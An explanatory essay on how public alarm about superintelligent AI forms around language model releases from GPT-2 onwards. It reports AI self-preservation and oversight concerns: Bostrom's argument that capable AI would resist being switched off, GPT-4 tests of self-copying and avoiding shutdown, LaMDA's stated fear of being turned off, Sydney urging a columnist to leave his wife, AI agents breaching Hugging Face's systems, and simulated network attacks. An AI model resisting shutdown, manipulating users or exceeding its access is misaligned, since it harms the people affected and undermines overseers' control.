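# Public fear of superintelligent AI: how it forms around language model releases, and how it compares with what the models have been shown to do

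## Superintelligence, scaling and public alarm: the basic ideas

In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced a text-writing program called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonations and spam. The samples in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) stayed coherent for a page or more, though the program usually needed a few tries to produce a good one and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

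The announcement did not mention a machine escaping human control, but that worry has returned with one language model after another since then. Public alarm here means worry among non-specialists, which pollsters measure directly and media researchers infer from news coverage. It does not include the warnings of people who build or study the systems, who may be more or less worried than the public. Whether the facts justify the alarm depends partly on what these programs are.

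### Language models and scaling

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability of each token that might come next, given the tokens before it. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the right token would have had a higher probability. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Most later models are also trained further to follow instructions.

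Researchers call the average prediction error the loss, and lower is better. The error on each token is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

Scaling means making models better by increasing their parameters, data and computation. The extra computation can be used in training or, in newer systems, while the model is working out an answer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. Every parameter is used in processing every token, so the two factors multiply, and training compute should have grown roughly a hundredfold if both models made the same number of passes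 through their data.

In 2019, OpenAI hypothesized that language models would keep improving with more computation and data. Researchers have since fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) to size, data or compute. If the hypothesis holds, a release matters beyond the model itself, because a bigger and better one will presumably follow. That is probably one reason a program that wrote patchy essays could start people talking about superintelligence.

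| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 (small version), November 2019 (full version) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 (paper), June 2020 (limited access) |
| ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5 | November 2022 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |

### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The idea of a machine that outthinks its makers is much older than language models. Irving John Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, presented a version of it to an IBM audience in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He argued that once engineers have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the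 aim of serving human beings. A few years later, Good (1962) suggested that after building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, engineers could probably match that of a baby by spending many times as much money, and that of the baby Newton by spending a small percentage more.

The version that people still quote came three years after that. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened on a hopeful note: human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that readers can also find in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* His argument goes like this:

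1. Suppose that an ultraintelligent machine exists.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine does it better than any person.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the cycle repeats. Good called this the "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence falls far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

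Step 1 is an assumption, because defining a machine doesn't show that anyone will build it. Step 3 depends on an unstated premise that since people built this machine, a better designer than people should be able to build a better one. That seems plausible for one round, but Step 4 requires it to hold for many, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" for this event in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word for runaway technical progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later restated Good's reasoning in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written on behalf of the Singularity Institute, an organization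 that aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the subject to a general readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition leaves open how the thing works and whether it is conscious. Bostrom also wrote the explosion as a ratio:

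rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the machine does most of the work on itself, optimization power grows in step with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. If it rises faster, growth slows down. Much of the dispute is therefore about recalcitrance, which no one can measure yet because the machine does not exist.

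An intelligence explosion would not necessarily be a catastrophe, and Good had addressed the danger by specifying that the machine be "docile". Bostrom argued that nobody should count on docility, because a very capable machine could have almost any final goal, and because machines with very different goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Through this argument, superintelligence became a standard example of an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe.

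Film and fiction gave the public images of dangerous AI long before today's language models. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, takes its example from the novel *Colossus*, in which a computer built to manage American nuclear weapons turns on its makers. HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and the machines of *The Terminator* (1984) are better known. However, according to *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of science fiction stories, tales of technology leading humanity to extinction do not seem to be the majority. Fiction supplied the image of a machine with a voice and a plan of its own. A chatbot that writes "I" fits that image far better than a chess program does, but this doesn't show whether it has a plan.

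### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussion of a new release tends to move from "this model can do X" to "models will come to exceed people at everything", and then to "the danger is near". Any of these claims could be true while the others were false.

Testing can settle whether a model can do a particular task. A capability finding is a documented result on what a particular model did under stated conditions. These findings often come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-2 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. GPT-2 got 70.7% right, a record at the time, while people scored more than 92%. Developers now report many capability findings in a system card, a document that accompanies a release and covers the model's tests, limits and risks.

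The conditions of a test matter as much as the score. OpenAI picked its published GPT-2 samples by hand and estimated that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. GPT-2 could therefore write a reasonable passage about Brexit, but it did not do so reliably.

No result of this sort establishes that models will exceed people at everything. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, distinguishes performance in one domain from superintelligence, which requires a system to be either far better than all humans or unbeatable in each cognitive domain. Tic-tac-toe shows why the definition includes "unbeatable", since perfect play is easy and a superintelligence could only draw against a competent person. A pocket calculator is far better than all humans at arithmetic, but people don't fear it. The relevant evidence is whether scores rise together across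 very different tasks, whether scaling keeps improving performance, and whether some abilities continue to lag. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar that people often use as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. It usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ, so whether an announcement that AGI has arrived is correct may depend on the definition used.

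The claim that "the danger is near" combines a prediction about timing with a judgement about harm. Rates of progress and the record of past forecasts both help in assessing the timing. One current measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Among past forecasts, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, an online list of such predictions, counts this one as wrong. That error counts against Good's timing but does little to weaken the argument for an intelligence explosion.

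A fast-improving AI system might be docile, so judging whether it would cause harm requires separate evidence about what it pursues and whether people can stop it. AI can also be dangerous without being superintelligent. The misuse that OpenAI feared in 2019 required only a cheap source of plausible text.

### How worry spreads

People may become more worried because they have learned that models are more capable, which is the simplest explanation. But social scientists have also described ways in which worry can grow or shrink while the evidence stays the same. The three accounts below all predate GPT-style language models.

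Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause an uproar. They described news of a hazard as a signal that passes through "amplification stations" such as scientists, journalists, activist groups, government agencies and friends. Each station filters and interprets the signal, then passes on an altered version. Society's responses have effects that set off further rounds of this process. For example, radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant probably caused no deaths, but the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power.

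On this account, a large volume of information can amplify a risk, whether or not the information is accurate. Public disputes between experts, dramatic presentation, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud can do the same. Kasperson and colleagues also emphasized an event's "signal value", or what it suggests about future harm. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb society little, because everyone understands trains, while a small accident in a poorly understood system suggests that worse is coming. A language model that did something its developers could not explain would have high signal value even if it hurt nobody.

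If the social amplification framework is right, concern should rise with the amount of coverage even when the coverage is balanced, and unexplained behaviour should alarm people more than the same harm from a familiar technology. But the stations can also weaken a signal, as Kasperson and colleagues thought had happened with smoking and indoor radon. Whichever way opinion moves, it can be explained afterwards as amplification or attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that they had a "fledgling conceptual framework" rather than a finished theory.

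Some evidence still supports the idea of social amplification. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling amplified the risk. *Social amplification of risk: The media and public response*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that social processes substantially shape the impacts of such events. It also linked the amplification systematically to characteristics of the risks themselves, which counts against the idea that any hazard can become a scare.

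In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) emphasize what people learn from one another. They start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. Suppose three neighbours say that a local dump causes cancer. A fourth, who has tested nothing, may reason that they cannot all be wrong, which is an informational cascade. A fifth has doubts but keeps quiet to avoid seeming callous, which makes the cascade reputational as well, and the next person to arrive sees unanimous alarm. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and people who deliberately try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

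Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. By their account, residents, reporters and politicians alarmed one another until Congress passed an expensive clean-up law in 1980, although follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among residents.

In a cascade, beliefs should shift suddenly without a major change in the scientific evidence. Similar societies should also come to fear different things, depending on which cascade starts; Kuran and Sunstein point to nuclear power, which France largely accepted and many Americans feared. If people also voice fears to protect their reputations, they should express more worry in public than in an anonymous survey. Kuran and Sunstein stress that relying on others is often rational for someone with little information, and that campaigns to set off cascades often do good by drawing attention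 to neglected problems. They also note that social pressure can lead most people to dismiss a grave risk. You therefore can't judge whether a belief is false from the fact that it spread through a cascade.

The third account is about the text itself. Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them stand out, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or praise, and what to do about it. Using only correct facts, a reporter could have presented GPT-2 as a new tool for forgers, a step towards uncontrollable machines or a publicity stunt. Frames exist in the sender, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture, so an article's frame may not take hold in a reader who already has another. If framing matters, randomly chosen groups given the same facts in different frames should judge them differently,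 which is easy to test. A frame might also change an issue's salience, which in polling means how high the issue ranks among a person's concerns, since someone can call AI very dangerous and still be much more concerned about paying the rent.

Amplification, framing and cascades all predict more worry after a heavily publicized release, and so does the hypothesis that people are responding to evidence. A rise in worry after a launch is therefore weak support for any of them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary one factor while holding the others fixed. If more coverage with the same content raises worry, that favours amplification. If new wording around the same facts raises it, that favours framing. If worry changes when people learn only what others think, a cascade is the likelier explanation. But if worry follows what the models have been shown to do more closely than it follows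 coverage, wording or other people's opinions, people are mostly responding to evidence.

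## Model releases and the alarm around them

Model releases are convenient for studying how public fear forms, because the developer's claims, the test results and the first headlines usually appear within days of one another. The main fear has shifted from forged text in 2019 to extinction in 2023 and cyberattacks in 2026.

### GPT-2 and the "robot apocalypse"

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published a technical paper and the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the other three, along with the training data and training code. The dangers OpenAI listed were all forms of human misuse.

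OpenAI was not sure that withholding the model was right, and it knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. It argued that a delay would limit how many organizations could publish such a model at first, and would give AI researchers time to discuss when to withhold results, as people in biotechnology and computer security had been doing for years. OpenAI promised to return to the question publicly after six months.

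The headlines were stronger than OpenAI's own statement, which cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The next day, the Independent published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the Guardian's was "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse". "Too dangerous" describes the program itself, while OpenAI's worry was uncertain and concerned how people might use it. "Robot apocalypse", perhaps a joke, suggests a machine uprising rather than a person using the program for forgery. IEEE Spectrum later called the media reaction "overblown" and connected it to the Frankenstein story that people often tell about AI.

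The stories appeared together because OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. The Next Web considered this embargo a normal way to announce a result, and suggested that an accurate headline would have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". EFF, a digital rights organization, made the more serious complaint that a few journalists got access to the full model while researchers outside OpenAI did not. As a result, almost nobody independent could check the most dramatic claims when readers first saw them.

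Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, followed the coverage in a post available through Zeus News. He wrote that within days, nearly every news site had a version of the story, and most were paraphrasing the outlets that broke it. The volume of coverage is therefore a poor measure of danger. If a hundred articles derive from three or four, and those derive from one briefing, they contain roughly one judgement about the model.

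Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction to GPT-2 among academics who worked on language as largely negative. They claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it private except to generate hype. Howard himself was worried about the technology and had warned that it could fill the web with plausible prose and drown out everyone else.

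Lipton called GPT-2's results "interesting but not surprising". Other groups had already trained large language models, such as Google's BERT, and he thought any of dozens of strong laboratories might have taken the same step within a month or two. A reader who directed a health communication centre at Northwestern University replied that Lipton had missed how the public sees such results. The reader had published on machine learning decades earlier but had no idea that programs could now write long, coherent passages. Lipton was comparing GPT-2 with the previous month's work, while the reader was comparing it with whatever he had last seen, perhaps years before. Both comparisons were reasonable. Gradual progress will look sudden to people who check on a field only occasionally, even if every article they read is accurate.

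The argument about OpenAI's motive is harder to settle. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of using the danger as clickbait. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI told VentureBeat they were being cautious because they weren't highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. Lipton suspected both sides were partly right, since OpenAI's staff often spoke about misuse but the company also had a history of promoting immature work on its blog. An embargoed launch fits either account. A company can seek attention for a real danger, so OpenAI's motive doesn't show how dangerous the model was.

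EFF's objection applies whatever OpenAI's motive was. OpenAI had listed possible harms without rigorously assessing how likely or serious they were. It also called its decision "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishing it after it is repaired. But no maker can repair the problem of convincing fake text, so there is no clear point at which to publish. EFF wanted OpenAI to give academics full access. Anandkumar added that secrecy would mostly hurt students and researchers with few resources, while doing little to stop a determined forger from building a copy.

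People who worked on AI policy responded much more favourably. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that they largely welcomed an attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. They were judging the precedent rather than the model, which may explain much of their disagreement with the machine learning researchers.

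#### What OpenAI found in nine months

OpenAI turned the delay into a staged release, publishing versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It hoped to use what it had learned from each smaller model to decide about the next larger one. It shared the larger models with outside partners and published samples of the output so that other researchers could build detectors.

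OpenAI also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into people with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. In public forums they found people discussing the misuse of GPT-2 but no evidence of anyone doing it. Those people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and their discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention had prompted it. If they were right, the warnings about misuse brought GPT-2 to the attention of people who might misuse it, a small example of the secondary effects in Kasperson and colleagues' account of amplification. However, the evidence is only OpenAI's reading of forum posts, and a government or a competent criminal group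 would not have planned its work there.

By November OpenAI had results from its partners:

- Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19, and this made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.
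- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts. The results could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology, so the misuse was possible in practice.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for use on its own. To see why, suppose that the detector also flagged 5% of human writing by mistake, and that one text in a hundred came from GPT-2. Then about five out of six flagged texts would be the work of people.

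OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the model. It seems more likely that the danger was never serious than that the delay helped, because a similar model built by two students was freely available from August and no wave of forgeries followed. But nine months is a short time, and OpenAI's warning was as much about later models as about GPT-2, since it expected the risk to grow as generated text became more reliable.

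### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reports that it can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. When OpenAI's researchers told it that to "screeg" something means to swing a sword at it, the model wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed" at each other and then went for ice cream. The researchers also tested whether people could recognize news articles written by GPT-3. For the most convincing one, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of the judgements were correct. Guessing would give about half, so the article misled people. The easiest to recognize was about an actor's dinner jacket, which people judged correctly 61% of the time.

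The same paper also lists GPT-3's weaknesses. The model repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost the thread of long passages. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and it did little better than chance at deciding whether one sentence implied another. Some of its test scores were also suspect. The researchers had tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug left many of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. They found 132 problems from one pronoun test in the training data, although the score was only 2.6% lower on the questions that seemed clean. They also doubted that making the model bigger would be enough, writing that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". They suggested having models learn goals from people, using reinforcement learning, and training on images.

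*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) similarly reports that untrained readers could not distinguish GPT-3's writing from human writing in any of three kinds of text. The readers relied on surface features and underestimated what such models could do. Training them with examples did not make them significantly more accurate across all three kinds.

Most of the public learned about GPT-3 through journalism. On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, describes how the newspaper made it. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, gave GPT-3 a brief for about 500 words on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI", along with an opening whose narrator says it is an artificial intelligence, says many people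 see it as a threat to humanity, and promises not to destroy them. Porr generated eight essays, and Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor who commissioned the piece, combined the passages she found most thought-provoking. Readers shared the published article more than 46,000 times.

Almost everything frightening about the essay therefore came from people. The prompt introduced a machine speaking in the first person and the subject of human extinction, and the model continued in the same vein. People also assembled the essay from the best parts of eight attempts, so it could be very good even if a typical attempt was not. For example, if a program writes a striking passage in only 3 attempts out of 10, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts includes such a passage is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

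Criticism began the same day with The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), which pointed to an editor's note under the essay. The note disclosed the prompt and the splicing, but the Guardian had not published the eight originals, so readers couldn't tell how much the editing had improved them. Charlie Beckett, a media professor at the London School of Economics, told Tobitt that the essay was reasonable journalism but that the "scary robots" premise was a clichéd way to present a piece of software. Fontanella-Khan replied that editors treat human contributors the same way, and that the piece represented GPT-3's best output. That is a fair defence of the essay as journalism, but it does not justify the word "entire" in the headline. A few days later, as Smith notes in California Magazine, the Guardian ran a response by Albert Fox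 Cahn called "A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3."

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reached far more people, but its announcement was much quieter. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free "research preview" for collecting feedback. Trainers wrote sample conversations for a GPT-3.5 model to imitate, then ranked alternative replies. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scored highly. This was close to the remedy that GPT-3's developers had proposed. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", changed its answer when a question was reworded, and followed harmful instructions. The announcement contained no benchmark scores and did not mention superintelligence.

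The model underlying ChatGPT had finished training early in 2022, months before the public noticed it. Extra training made it easier to talk to, but the biggest change for most people was that they could try it themselves for free. Until then, they had mostly judged language models from samples picked by a company or a newspaper. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Public attention seems to have depended more on access than on the model's raw ability, though the two are hard to separate because OpenAI made the model easier to talk to and freely available at the same time.

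### GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement

The argument turned to superintelligence in earnest with GPT-4. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 and reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data. The system card did address loss of control, reporting that outside testers had found an early version ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. This was reassuring about that version under those conditions, but it did not show that later models would lack these abilities.

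Later that month, fourteen researchers at Microsoft, led by Sébastien Bubeck, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had spent months testing an early version of GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology. They tried to invent tasks it was unlikely to have seen before, such as drawing a unicorn in a language meant for technical diagrams, or stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, but they also described clear failures, especially at planning ahead. The model often got short sums wrong unless it wrote out the steps.

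Critics pointed out that outsiders could not repeat the experiments, because Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that the public never received. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data, so nobody could confirm that the tasks were new. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the paper as an example of companies using the research-paper format for public relations. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. These are good reasons to treat the paper as a collection of striking examples, not as a reliable measure of how often GPT-4 succeeds. They don't show that the examples were false, and once GPT-4 was public, people could try similar tasks for themselves.

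The main dispute was over the word "sparks". Bubeck and colleagues had shown that one model could do something sensible in many fields without special training. That breadth is part of what people mean by general intelligence. But the experiments could not show whether it is an early stage of AGI or a different thing that resembles it, because that depends on whether the missing parts, such as planning, will come from further work on the same kind of model.

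About a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and a loss of control over civilization. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

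The letter cited the *Sparks* paper for its claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Within days, informal experiments on an unreleased model had become part of the case for a worldwide pause. The letter also warned of loss of control, which GPT-4 had not shown, and for this it cited earlier books and papers about the risks of advanced AI. GPT-4 was not the only possible trigger for the alarm, since Microsoft's Bing chatbot had startled reporters with its behaviour in February.

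People criticized the letter for opposing reasons. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little and wanted an indefinite pause. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and others argued that the letter amplified a science fiction scenario instead of addressing harms already happening. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it left out most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. No pause followed, and a year later the institute observed that companies had put vast sums into training even larger systems.

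On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement cited no evidence. Its organizers relied on the list of signatories to make it easier for experts to voice serious concern.

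Altman could sign this statement after criticizing the pause letter because it gives no probability or date and contains no demand that anyone stop anything. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign alongside someone who puts it at 50%. The statement therefore showed that many prominent researchers took the risk seriously, which was news to much of the public, but not how large they thought it was. Critics suspected the company heads of wanting to make their products seem more powerful or to shape regulation in their own favour. That suspicion applies less to the academics who signed. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, answered the charge that extinction risk distracts from present harms by saying that societies can manage both at once.

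### GPT-5 and the talk of a wall

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation. Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. Many users were unimpressed. Some missed the warmer manner of an older model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn and then restored for paying customers within days. On the first day, a fault in the system that chose between a quick version of GPT-5 and a slower, more careful one made its answers worse. Commentators began to ask whether scaling up models had stopped producing major improvements.

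But that month METR, a research organization that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, found a longer time horizon for GPT-5 than for any model it had tested before. The discrepancy came partly from what people compared GPT-5 with. OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, so regular users saw a small improvement over a model a few months old, although the improvement over the GPT-4 of March 2023 was large. The name had also led people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

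GPT-5's launch was unusual because it disappointed people. It made them feel that progress had stopped while test scores were still rising, which suggests that excitement around a successful launch is not a good measure of progress either.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 two developers again restricted access to new models, Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra in September. This time the fear was mostly about computer security, and there was more to measure.

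The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. A small gain in reliability at each step can produce an increase this large. If every step had the same independent chance of success and the model could not retry, finishing 30% of runs would require about 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing 60% would require about 98.4%. Real runs do not fit these assumptions exactly.

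Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, and two equally capable models would fairly often differ by 3 or more successes. The April result does show that the model could carry out the entire sequence, but not whether it could do so against a real company with staff who notice an intruder and respond.

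Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, argued in May 2026 that the panic over Mythos was misplaced. He had signed the pause letter three years earlier, so he does not dismiss every warning about AI. The test results give some reason to doubt the panic, since they concern a single skill in a simulated setting. But an outside body had watched the model complete the attack, whereas the forgers of 2019 were hypothetical.

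OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. In the April 2025 version of that framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish given only a general goal. This definition does not require superintelligence. OpenAI also assigned the rating itself, and limited access again makes it hard for outsiders to check. When Astra appeared, the public already knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July.

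### Comparing the releases

These seven releases are well known because people reacted to them. A fair test of whether capability drives alarm would also have to include the many models that drew no such reaction. One example from Lipton's account is BERT, which Google published openly a few months before GPT-2. It changed language research without comparable headlines about its danger. The seven cases also differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused the alarm. ChatGPT was free as well as conversational, and GPT-4 came with a paper about AGI and then a petition. Headlines and open letters also record the views of editors and signatories, which may differ from those of the general public.

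| Release | What the developer stressed | Main evidence at the time | Reaction and aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | People might misuse generated text | Selected samples and language tests | "Robot apocalypse" headlines and charges of hype; full release in November with no strong evidence of misuse |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Learning a task from a few examples | Readers often took its articles for human work; long list of failings | Guardian essay spliced from eight outputs; criticism of the headline and editing |
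| ChatGPT, November 2022 | A free preview to gather feedback | Stated limitations, no benchmark scores | Very rapid public adoption |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | High exam scores | System card; informal experiments in *Sparks* | Pause letter and extinction statement; no pause |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Expert-level answers | Longer time horizon than earlier models | Disappointment and talk of a wall |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted access | 3 of 10 simulated network attacks completed | Panic, and Marcus's argument against it; a newer version completed 6 of 10 |
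| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Critical" cyber rating | OpenAI's own assessment | Restricted access; too recent to judge the aftermath |

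## Reports of models behaving unexpectedly

Some of the strongest alarm about AI has followed news that a model did something its developer had not planned. Headline writers often treat a strange conversation, a staged test and an unplanned act on a real computer system as the same kind of event, but these events support very different conclusions about a model's ability, intent and danger. Intent here means a lasting tendency to pursue some result, which a program could have without being conscious.

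A conversation shows that a model can write certain sentences but reveals little about its intent, because a model trained on human writing can continue a love letter or a horror story as readily as a recipe, and what it writes depends heavily on what the person typed. Such conversations are dangerous mainly to people who take the model's words at face value.

A staged test shows what a model does in a situation researchers have built. They can run it hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, so it's a good way to measure tendencies. But it can't show how often the situation comes up outside the laboratory, and a model may act differently if it recognizes the test.

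When a model does something unplanned on a real system, the incident proves that it could do so under those conditions, and any victim is real. Because nobody chose the conditions in advance, it is harder than in a planned test to work out which of them mattered.

### LaMDA and Sydney

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had come to think that LaMDA, a language model the company had built for conversation, was sentient. Lemoine had been testing whether it produced hate speech. He published an interview in which LaMDA described itself as a person and wrote that it had a deep fear of being turned off. Google reviewed and rejected his claims. It put him on leave and dismissed him in July.

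The interview is less surprising in light of Lemoine's questions. He raised the subject of sentience himself, telling LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient and asking if that was true. He had also edited the published text together from several sessions. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it did not. Lemoine said it had answered like a robot because she had treated it like one. If he was right, both answers depended on the questioner, and neither is good evidence about what LaMDA was.

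A model trained on human conversation would probably claim to have feelings when prompted in this way, whether or not it had any. If the chance of such a claim is 90% either way, seeing the claim should not change your opinion about whether the model has feelings. This doesn't prove that LaMDA lacked them.

The conversation that reached the most people took place the following February. Microsoft had just added a chatbot that ran on an early version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours. The chatbot used the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name. It wrote that it wanted to be free and alive and that it loved Roose, and it urged him to leave his wife.

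Roose had steered the chatbot toward some of this by introducing Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the hidden part of a personality, and asking it to describe its own. But he didn't ask for the declarations of love, and the chatbot returned to them after he tried to change the subject. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the system, and within days it limited each conversation to five exchanges.

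The column is weak evidence that Sydney wanted anything. OpenAI's own chatbot soon ran on GPT-4 as well and drew few comparable reports, which suggests that the persona came from how Microsoft had trained and set up its version. The episode had high signal value, in Kasperson and colleagues' terms, because it showed that Microsoft had released a product without foreseeing how it would behave in a long conversation.

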